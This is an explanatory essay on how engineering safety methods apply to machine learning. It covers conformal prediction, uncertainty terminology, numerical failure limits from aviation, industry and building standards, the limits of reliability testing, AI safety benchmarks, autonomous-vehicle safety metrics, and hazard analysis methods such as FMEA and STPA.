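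4. For each new image, list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.97, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.03.

To prove this, we can add the new image's true score to the other 999 and sort all 1,000. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to be in any position. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the true label is on the list. A clear photograph may get one label and a blurred one may get six, so the length of the list also indicates how uncertain the model is.

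The proof requires the calibration examples and the new image to be exchangeable, which means shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

The 99% is an average over all images from the source. Suppose a car takes 98% of its images by day and 2% at night. If the lists contain the true label for 99.6% of the daytime images and 70% of the night ones, the overall figure is 0.98 × 99.6% + 0.02 × 70% = 99%. The guarantee holds even though the lists miss 30% of the true labels at night. For this reason, the National Academies committee wants engineers to check calibration separately in each driving scenario.

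The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the researcher might have drawn. For any particular set of 999 images, the true rate will usually be between about 98.3% and 99.5%.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because the new images no longer come from the same source as the calibration examples. If the car moves to a place where half its driving is at night, the rate drops to 0.5 × 99.6% + 0.5 × 70%, or about 85%. The model and the threshold haven't changed, and nothing in the method alerts the driver. The National Academies committee describes the same problem in medicine, where a system trained on patients at a university hospital can do worse on veterans or people in rural areas. Shifts can also happen because the training data came from a simulator or missed some of the operating conditions.

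Very low error rates also require a lot of data. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration examples, and a target of one error in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the sorted scores, and the only safe list includes every label. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) deals with the shortage of calibration data in engineering, where each example may be an expensive test or simulation.

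### Do they mean the same thing by "epistemic"?

Machine learning researchers took the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" from risk modelling, according to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023). They usually write "aleatoric" and define it slightly differently.

According to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends on the person building the model. It is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. In machine learning, the most cited definition, according to Young, is that epistemic uncertainty "can be explained away given enough data". Enough data here usually means more data of the same kind.

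Young shows the problem with this using a toy example. Someone has secretly set a switch to 0 or 1. In room A, a machine prints random bits unrelated to the switch. In room B, a machine prints the switch's setting. A researcher who collects data only in room A has to predict what the machine in room B will print. The uncertainty isn't aleatory, because anyone who knew the setting could predict the output exactly. But no number of printouts from room A will reduce it, even though a single printout from room B would remove it.

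Roads present many conditions that a model's training data may not cover. A model trained on a million photographs of dry roads may not recognize ice, and data from a short drive on ice could help more than another million photographs of dry roads. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data of the same kind will reduce and the part that requires a different source of data. This fits the 2009 definition well, since an engineer who refines a model or orders a new kind of test changes the source of information.

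Other machine learning researchers also treat the distinction as relative. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen with approval and adds that giving a model more kinds of input can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. For a car with only a camera, more photographs won't reveal whether someone is standing behind a parked van. If the car also receives signals from a roadside sensor, the remaining uncertainty depends on how well the model has learned to use them.

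For language models, *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that where an uncertainty comes from is a separate question from whether anyone can reduce it. For example, better instructions might reduce disagreement among people who label the same text, though researchers tend to treat that disagreement as a fixed property of the data.

The word "model" also causes difficulty. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts physicists with machine learning researchers, who usually use "the model" to mean the trained function and have little insight into the process that produced their data. Their epistemic uncertainty is therefore mostly about the function's parameters. Structural engineers are closer to physicists, since they would also worry about whether they had the right equation for the load. So if a researcher reports low epistemic uncertainty, an engineer should ask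 whether this covers conditions missing from the training data or only means that the models in an ensemble gave similar predictions.

### Varshney's definition of safety

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, tried to bring the two traditions together in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which defines safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". He used "risk" to mean the expected cost of harm when its probabilities are known, and "uncertainty" to mean epistemic uncertainty, where someone could in principle learn the probabilities but hasn't. He counted an unwanted event as harmful only if its cost was high enough.

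He used this definition to explain why a low average loss isn't enough for a safe system:

- The training data may come from a different source than the data in use.
- Rare situations may be missing from the training data, so that the model's answers there depend on assumptions built into the learning method. The model may even report high confidence, because many classifiers are most confident far from the boundary between two labels, whether or not they have seen any data there.
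- An average over millions of cases may mean little to a clinic that uses the model on a handful of patients.
- The usual loss functions measure the error in a prediction and leave out what the error costs a person.

Varshney then applied the safety factor to machine learning. Let θ stand for something unknown about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the average loss (not resistance) of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) for the lowest average loss any available model could reach under them. A researcher can choose the model with the smallest worst-case ratio R(h, θ) / R*(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor, or the smallest worst-case difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ), which corresponds to a safety margin.

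Suppose θ is the share of driving at night, which could be anything from 5% to 50%, and only two detectors are available:

| | Errors by day | Errors at night | Average, 5% night | Average, 50% night | Worst gap from the better detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 11% | 4.0 points |
| Detector B | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 7% | 1.4 points |

A researcher who tests with 5% night driving would choose A. One who doesn't know where the car will go should choose B, because it never performs much worse than A.

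Varshney's definition differs from the one in safety standards, which treat a system as safe once its risk is tolerable. His calls for continually reducing risk and uncertainty, with no stopping point, so a regulator can't use it to decide when to approve a car. Its advantage is that it treats uncertainty separately from risk. An engineer who has to multiply a probability by a severity may be tempted to write down a number even when nobody knows the probability.

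### What each approach misses

The reliability index works well when engineers know which quantities matter and can measure them. They know from physics how load, length and material affect a beam, and from decades of records how strong the wind gets. But the formula covers only the quantities someone put into it, so it can leave out errors such as a builder forgetting a row of bolts. A β above 3 also depends on the extreme ends of the distributions, where there are few measurements to check whether the bell curve still fits.

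These problems are much worse for a learned component. A camera image consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can write down a probability distribution for everything that might appear on a road. The National Academies committee calls environments like this open worlds, because a system will encounter new objects even while it stays within its stated operating conditions. Novelty detectors catch some of these objects.

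The committee also thinks that engineers will have to change their traditional habit of removing as much uncertainty as they can during design. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead has to act while it is still uncertain, for example by slowing down until its camera gets a better view. To do this, it needs a probability that its designers can trust, so the probability must be calibrated.

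Machine learning methods can estimate probabilities without a physical model, but only for situations that resemble their data. They also count all errors equally unless someone adds information about the harm each could cause. For example, a prediction set that wrongly omits "pedestrian" counts the same as one that wrongly omits "litter bin".

Most research on calibration deals with a single label or number, but many machines have to make more complicated predictions. A medical system may have to predict the location, shape and volume of a tumour, and a car may have to predict the paths of everyone around it. According to the National Academies committee, research has yet to produce a general method for representing uncertainty about such predictions or for calibrating it.

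A common shortcut is to describe the whole prediction with a normal distribution in many dimensions, which the committee says is often a poor fit. For example, if a pedestrian at the kerb will either cross the road or stay where she is, a single bell curve for her position may be centred halfway across, where she is least likely to stop. Prediction sets are similarly difficult to build for chatbots, because there is no short list of possible answers to choose from.

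### Work that joins the two

Some recent engineering papers use both sets of tools. All of the following concern physical systems.

In *A Hybrid Gaussian Process–Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework*, De, Majumder and colleagues (2026) studied thin metal domes like those that close the ends of pressure vessels. Small dents can make a dome buckle at a much lower outside pressure than theory predicts, so engineers multiply the theoretical strength by a knockdown factor. In 582 experiments, this factor ranged from 0.10 to 1.09 and averaged 0.56. Design rules use a cautious value near the bottom of the measurements, which makes many domes heavier than necessary.

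De and colleagues trained several models to predict the factor from a dome's shape, material and quality of manufacture. They also checked how often each model's 95% intervals contained the measured value:

| Model | Typical error in the predicted factor | Measured values inside the 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.075 | 97.8% |
| Random forest | 0.059 | 82.7% |
| Support vector regression | 0.082 | 38.4% |

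The random forest had the smallest error of the three, but its intervals missed 17% of the measurements instead of 5%. De and colleagues call this decent calibration, but they go on to use a learned model to find designs that reach a target β, so a safety engineer might disagree. In the earlier beam example, an engineer who believed the standard deviation of the resistance was 25 instead of 50 would calculate a β of 4.2 instead of 3.1. The beam would seem about 80 times less likely to fail than it was.

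Conformal prediction is a way to correct such intervals. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) applies it to a standard type of surrogate model, a fast approximation of a slow engineering simulation. In *AK-MCS-C2*, Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026) use it to put bounds on a failure probability. Chabridon is a researcher at the French electricity company EDF.

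Their starting point is an established method for structures that are too complicated for the β formula. The engineer runs the slow simulation for a few combinations of load and strength, then fits a surrogate that predicts the margin between survival and failure, along with a standard deviation for each prediction. The surrogate sorts a large random sample of combinations into safe and failed, and the share that fail is the estimated failure probability. The engineer then runs the simulation again for the combination that the surrogate is least sure about, meaning the one with the lowest value of:

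U = |predicted margin| / standard deviation

This continues until every U is at least 2. The standard deviations depend on the surrogate's own assumptions, which is a weakness. Jaber and colleagues replace the standard deviations with conformal intervals based on how far the surrogate misses each simulation result when fitted without that result.

With a 5% target error, the main method's intervals have a proven coverage of only 90%, not 95%, and this is again an average over possible data sets. The proof also assumes that the simulation results are exchangeable, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately choosing new runs near the point of failure.

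*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) deals with leaks during the refuelling of hydrogen-powered ships. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. Existing sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed simulation takes hours. Flehmig and colleagues trained an ensemble of seven networks to estimate the size of a leak from its first ten seconds. A second model then forecasts how the gas will spread and gives an interval for each forecast.

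They tried two versions of the second model. One gave intervals that were too narrow and often missed the true concentration in large leaks. They chose the other, whose 95% intervals contained 99.0% of the measurements and whose 50% intervals contained 88.3%. Intervals that are too wide are safer than intervals that are too narrow, but they are less useful. The 95% intervals were on average about 13 percentage points wide, more than three times the concentration at which hydrogen can burn, so for many forecasts an operator may not be able to tell whether hydrogen will reach that concentration. The check used 14,694 sensor readings, but they came from only four leaks in a test channel, and readings from the same leak are closely related.

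Flehmig and colleagues use the model's forecasts only to advise the operators, who can increase ventilation or slow the refuelling. The final protection is a separate emergency shutdown with no learned components, which closes the valves when the sensors detect 4% hydrogen, whatever the forecast.

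## How much failure is acceptable, and how can it be shown?

Safety engineers work to numerical limits on failure that regulators and standards bodies publish in advance. Each limit has a unit, such as failures per hour or deaths per person per year. Machine learning researchers usually report the share of test questions a model gets wrong and leave others to decide whether that is good enough.

### The limits engineers work to

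The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives US aircraft manufacturers guidance on showing that an aircraft's systems are safe. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the limits it applies to workplaces and industrial sites in Great Britain. The table lists these alongside the limits for buildings and electronic safety equipment.

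| What the limit covers | Who sets it | Highest acceptable value | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary building in Europe (EN 1990) | European Committee for Standardization, with national adjustments | 7 in 100,000 | Chance of structural failure over 50 years |
| Ordinary building in the US, earthquakes aside (ASCE 7) | American Society of Civil Engineers | 3 in 100,000 for a gradual, local failure; 7 in 10 million for a sudden one that spreads | Chance of structural failure per year |
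| Safety function in constant use (IEC 61508) | International Electrotechnical Commission | 10⁻⁵ at level 1, falling to 10⁻⁸ at level 4 | Dangerous failures per hour |
| Safety function needed at most once a year (IEC 61508) | International Electrotechnical Commission | 1 in 10 at level 1, falling to 1 in 10,000 at level 4 | Failures per demand |
| Aircraft failure that could kill several people | US and European aviation regulators | 10⁻⁹ | Per flight hour, for each kind of failure |
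| Death of a worker | Britain's workplace safety regulator | 1 in 1,000 | Per person per year |
| Death of a member of the public | Britain's workplace safety regulator | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year |

These figures are hard to compare without converting them. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at the maximum risk for workers has a 1 in 2 million (5 × 10⁻⁷) chance of dying in each hour of work. That is 500 times the aviation figure, but the aviation figure covers only one of the many ways an aircraft can fail.

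For buildings, EN 1990 sets a target reliability index β of 3.8 over fifty years, so the beam in the earlier example, with a β of 3.1, would not meet it. The target is not a forecast of how many buildings will collapse, because the calculation leaves out human error, which causes most collapses.

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels. An engineer chooses one by working backwards from the acceptable risk to people. Suppose the pressure in a tank reaches a dangerous level once every 20 years and would then kill a neighbour unless a relief system worked. To keep the neighbour's risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, the system may fail at most once in 500 demands, since 1/20 × 1/500 = 1/10,000. Level 2 covers failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 demands, so the engineer would specify level 2 and require at most 1 failure in 500 demands.

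The FAA sorts aircraft failures by their worst effect. One that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit drops to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour if passengers could be injured, 10⁻⁷ if a few people could die, and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophe, which usually means losing the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. If about 100 kinds of failure could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

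A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, will accumulate 90 million hours. If a particular catastrophic failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, there is a 9% chance that it will ever happen in that fleet. This fits the FAA's description of such a failure as one that nobody should expect during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. The agency also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can occur. It also requires designs in which no single failure leads to a catastrophe.

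**British workplaces.** Employers have to do more than meet the upper limits on risk. In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death in construction was 1 in 21,438, already far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. But an employer who meets the limit must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a £50,000 guard would prevent 0.05 deaths over its life, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £100,000, so the employer should buy the guard. The employer could refuse the same guard if it cost £10 million. Below a risk of one in a million a year, HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions.

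Under a separate limit for large accidents, an industrial site is intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. This figure came from a decision about the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk from the plants, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. The wider British framework also began in public debate, when HSE published a comparison of nuclear and other risks in 1988 on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield.

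HSE describes its figures as guidelines for people to interpret with common sense. Industry uses them widely, but not always well, judging by the title of a paper by Stanley, Nicholls and other British risk consultants, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

### How machine learning researchers report failure

A test accuracy such as the pedestrian detector's 97% doesn't indicate how many images the detector will process in an hour or which mistakes could hurt someone. For a chatbot, the equivalent measure is often the share of harmful requests it refuses.

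Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would lead the company to add safeguards or hold a model back. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI set a threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The framework was meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

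That definition gives a severity but no probability. A threshold of this kind determines when a developer has to add protection but not how often the protection may fail, like a rule that every boiler above a certain pressure must have a relief valve. OpenAI's own leadership decided whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator.

### Is a 5% error rate comparable with 10⁻⁹?

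An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The National Academies committee contrasted this with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that it said current standards enable critical subsystems to reach. It called the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

The two figures are hard to compare because the 5% is a rate per image and the committee gave no unit for 10⁻⁹. The committee also wrote its goal as 99.99999999%, which corresponds to 10⁻¹⁰, and cited IEC 61508, where the strictest level allows up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

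Correcting the units makes the gap look even bigger. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 errors an hour. But most of them wouldn't hurt anyone. A classifier that confuses two breeds of dog has made an error on ImageNet, but a car should brake for either breed. A fair conversion has to follow each error through to the harm:

dangerous failures per hour = (situations per hour in which an error could cause harm) × (chance that the system is wrong for long enough to matter) × (chance that nothing else prevents the harm)

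Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 10 hours and has two seconds, or 20 images, to detect her. If it misses her in 5% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all 20 is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If an unusual coat confuses the software in one image, it will probably do so in the rest, and the chance of missing her in all 20 is close to 5%. So the car will miss between 10⁻²⁷ and 0.005 pedestrians an hour, depending on how closely the errors are related, which per-image accuracy doesn't measure. If a radar then detects 99% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the upper figure drops to 0.00005, or one every 20,000 hours.

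A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour isn't necessarily right for a car either. US roads have about one death for every 74 million miles driven, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). At an average of 30 miles an hour, this is 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or 400 times that target.

The committee's comparison therefore can't show how far a learned component is from being safe enough. The committee could more easily defend its conclusion about statistical learning by arguing that nobody could confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing.

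### What testing can show

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

If the system passes such a test, we can rule out any rate that would have made this result very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, which gives a limit with 95% confidence:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

A thousand hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 per hour. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, one system would have to run without failing for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. A single failure in n hours of testing raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if engineers change the software to fix the problem, they have to start counting again.

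The same bound applies to independent test questions. If a chatbot refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests, its true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, it would answer about 3,000 of a million such requests. This estimate assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will send, which is doubtful when some people are looking for requests the chatbot will answer.

Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing could confirm the failure rates that aviation requires. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other evidence, including the quality of the development process and experience with earlier products, could make up for the limits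 of testing. They found that it helped too little to justify a claim of a failure rate near 10⁻⁹.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record is a weak basis for prediction. If someone starts by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another n hours is only 50%. On that assumption, a system that had run for ten years without an accident would have an even chance of running for another ten without one.

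### How engineers get round the limit

Engineers rarely try to test a whole system to 10⁻⁹. For hardware, they usually combine parts that have to fail together. One of the FAA's worked examples has a part that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a backup that fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The flight lasts 2.5 hours. Nobody would notice a failed backup until the next check, which could be 1,000 hours later. The calculation is:

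(10⁻⁷ × 2.5) × (4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) = (2.5 × 10⁻⁷) × (4 × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁹

Testing can confirm a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This takes 750,000 hours without a failure, which 1,000 units could accumulate in about a month. But this design fails the FAA's rules despite its combined figure of 10⁻⁹, because the backup has a 1 in 250 chance of having already failed unnoticed and the rules allow only 1 in 1,000. To comply, the manufacturer would have to check the backup more often.

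As in the roof example, multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a fire that destroys both parts or a mistake in their common design. Hardware parts wear out at different times, but copies of the same program contain the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli considered having separate teams write different versions, but pointed out that the teams may make similar mistakes and that showing otherwise would take as much testing as before.

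For complex software, aviation regulators therefore accept a different kind of evidence. The FAA recognises that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can list every state the system could be in. Manufacturers can instead use "development assurance", in which they write down all the requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them and limits the effects of any faults. The worse the possible effects of a failure, the stricter the process. Manufacturers then claim that they developed the software carefully enough for its role, without measuring its failure rate. This approach is difficult to apply to a learned component, which has no complete written requirements to check.

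Another way is to reduce how reliable the software has to be. If a simple mechanical backup can prevent most of the accidents, the software may need to work only 9,999 times out of 10,000, and 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that.

### What AI safety benchmarks measure

Developers often support claims about the safety of general-purpose models with benchmark scores. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* to see how much these scores reveal about risk. They coded each by hand for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how it connects its scores to the real world.

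| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 |
| Covers only known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges, not whole conversations | 143 |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

Only two benchmarks looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative because hand-coding involves judgment, but a few coding errors could not explain the largest differences.

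A safety engineer would notice that most of these benchmarks leave out severity and exposure, meaning how often the dangerous situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest a first correction for exposure:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. They used the share of such queries in a large collection of real conversations to estimate that the model would comply with a self-harm request in about 1 of every 100,000 queries and a hate request in about 7. The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the estimated compliance rates differ sevenfold. Their figures for violence and sexual content are consistent only if the two query shares are swapped, so it isn't clear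 which of those categories is the larger problem.

In another example, they estimated what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in damages each year. They multiplied a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to bypass the model's safeguards (1%), the share of violations that lead to legal action (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591). The result is roughly $10,000. Several of the inputs are guesses, but the calculation lists them separately, so a critic can dispute any one of them.

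Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was still about 14 times higher, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Two models with the same score can therefore present very different risks to the public. However, these numbers are not counts of actual injuries, and the automated grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of the 30 answers compared.

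Exposure estimates based on past conversations can show how often people ask about self-harm, but they are weaker for rare, deliberate attacks, whose frequency depends on what attackers discover next. Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a harmful answer may repeat what the user already knew, and a harmless-looking answer may supply the last piece of information someone needed. Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as a structural engineer would, but nobody has a record of past failures on which to base the size of that margin.

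Benchmarks are still useful for comparing versions of a model or finding a particular weakness, but a score should not be treated as evidence that a model is safe to release.

### Why a lower accident rate may not be enough

One standard for automated vehicles is that they be safer than human drivers, which the industry calls a positive risk balance. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, accept this as necessary but argue that it isn't sufficient.

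Safety is hard to measure because deaths are rare. If the average is one death per 74 million miles, a company would need about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles were no worse. When Koopman and Widen wrote in 2024, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. Minor crashes give earlier evidence, but they may not predict deaths well. In his more recent essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman says that no company yet has enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about deaths. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, note that public crash reports don't include the miles driven, so independent researchers can't calculate crash rates from them.

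The average human driver is also a poor comparison, because the average includes drunk drivers, old cars and snowstorms, while a robotaxi may be a new car on city streets in good weather. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy." Suppose a company sells cars with automatic emergency braking, which makes them much safer, and self-driving software, which makes them slightly more dangerous. The cars still have fewer crashes than the average car, so the software looks safe. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although the cars were still said to do much better than the US average.

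Their main objection would remain even with perfect data. Koopman asks readers to imagine that all US cars become automated and annual road deaths drop from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) give the less extreme example of vehicles that halve total deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. They also note that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. A robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash can endanger someone else by blocking a fire engine.

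They therefore want to define safety as meeting a set of constraints. A vehicle would have to do at least as well as human drivers overall, but it couldn't shift risk onto a vulnerable group, break traffic laws without good reason, or drive in a way that would make a person lose their licence. Doing well on one constraint couldn't make up for failing another.

The obvious reply is that if a vehicle would prevent thousands of deaths but fails one constraint, keeping it off the road means that those people die. Their lives matter just as much even though nobody can name them. Koopman and Widen cite a report that popularised the idea of deploying vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. The school-crossing example is also mainly about what the public will accept, which is not the same as what is right. Koopman replies that saving lives is good, and that a vehicle which saves somewhat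 fewer lives at first but meets the other constraints can improve later.

The strength of this reply depends on how hard the constraints are to meet. If a software update would stop cars from running red lights, there is little reason to tolerate the deaths in the meantime. If it would take ten years, the case for deploying sooner is much stronger. But engineers already use several limits together. HSE has one limit for each person's risk and another for accidents that kill many people at once, so the operator of an industrial site can't use a good national average to justify a high risk to its neighbours.

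### Should general-purpose models have numerical limits?

Regulators could try to set similar limits for general-purpose models. HSE's limit is one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed 5,000 people would be tolerable at most once in 500,000 years. HSE intended its figure only for major industrial sites, so this calculation is an illustration and not a recommendation.

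A number like this would have three advantages. Society, rather than the company, would decide how much risk to accept, as Chauncey Starr recommended. The limit would also cover the total effect of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, for whom a tiny failure rate per conversation can add up to many harmful answers. And to show that it met the limit, a developer would have to list each step from a dangerous request to a death and give an estimate for each, as Yu and colleagues did for copyright.

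The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. A clean record can't show that the limit has been met, because by the 3/n rule that would take 1.5 million years without such an event. The developer would have to calculate the risk from its parts, but no one has good data on some of them, such as how many groups would attempt an attack with a model's help or how many would succeed. These numbers could also change as attackers learn and companies replace their models every few months. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international group of experts, called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma": governments may have to act before there is good evidence of a risk, or else wait and find themselves unprepared.

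A poor estimate can be worse than none if it makes a guess look like a measurement. Suppose two analysts each estimate a total by multiplying their values for six unknown steps. If one analyst's value for every step is 3.2 times the other's, their totals will differ by a factor of about 1,000 (3.2⁶). The company that wants to release the model would be tempted to choose the lower values.

Engineers can regulate a failure without knowing its probability. For certain failures of emergency lighting and evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of setting probability limits, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the chance of each scenario. Its rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also doesn't depend on an exact probability.

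The same division could work for general-purpose models. A regulator could set limits, in failures per request, on failures that can be measured, such as a filter missing requests of a known type. For risks that can't be measured this way, it could require a design in which no single failure, such as one successful trick against the model, is enough to cause a catastrophe. This would be weaker than a proven limit on deaths per year, since an attacker who defeats one safeguard may know how to defeat the next. It would still be stricter than a capability threshold alone, because a developer would have to show how well its safeguards work and what happens when one fails.

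## What can engineering hazard analysis find in an AI system?

Safety engineers try to list hazards before they estimate risk, because they can't estimate the probability of an accident they haven't imagined. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system part by part. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from the losses people want to prevent and work back to the decisions that could cause them. Engineers use both methods on aircraft and nuclear plants, and researchers have recently tried them on AI.

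### Going through the parts

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied it to a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from written descriptions. One of their analyses covered the filters that clean up the training data. The steps are:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process. One step here was to filter out text that isn't in English.
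2. List the ways each one can go wrong, called failure modes. The filter might remove English words that are new, or that only some social groups use.
3. Describe the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. The model can't draw what the missing words describe, so it is less useful to artists from those groups.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is, from 1 to 10. The filter may not recognise recent words.
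5. Identify how anyone would notice the failure, and score this from 1 (almost certain to notice) to 10 (almost certain to miss it).
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the missing words score 4 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 9 for detection, so the product is 4 × 8 × 9 = 288. Another filter might let private medical photographs into the training data, with scores of 9, 3 and 4 and a product of 108. The team would deal with the missing words first, although the photographs could do more harm. The scores are also ranks, so a severity of 8 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a 4. A careful team would look at every severe failure, whatever its product.

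### Why Leveson starts with the whole system

FMEA works best when accidents begin with a part that goes wrong. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argues that accidents in complex systems often begin in other ways. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI, starting with her claim that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

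Suppose a diabetic patient has an automatic insulin pump. The sensor measures her blood sugar correctly, the software calculates the right dose for that reading, and the pump delivers it. But a nurse has just given her an injection that the software doesn't account for, so she gets too much insulin and is harmed even though every part worked reliably. A pump that stops every few days is unreliable, but it isn't very dangerous if it sounds an alarm each time so that the patient can inject herself.

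Leveson describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and depends on how the parts, including people and organisations, interact. Dobbe gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The crashes can be blamed partly on faulty sensors and badly designed automation, but the US House of Representatives also found commercial pressure, wrong assumptions about pilots, and too much influence by Boeing over its own oversight. Reliable parts still matter, since working sensors might have prevented the crashes.

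Dobbe's main AI example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Its developers can adjust the model until its predictions meet some measure of fairness. But if officers still patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and the next model will learn from those arrests. A developer who examines only the model will miss this. Dobbe (2025) has since restated his argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the *International AI Safety Report*.

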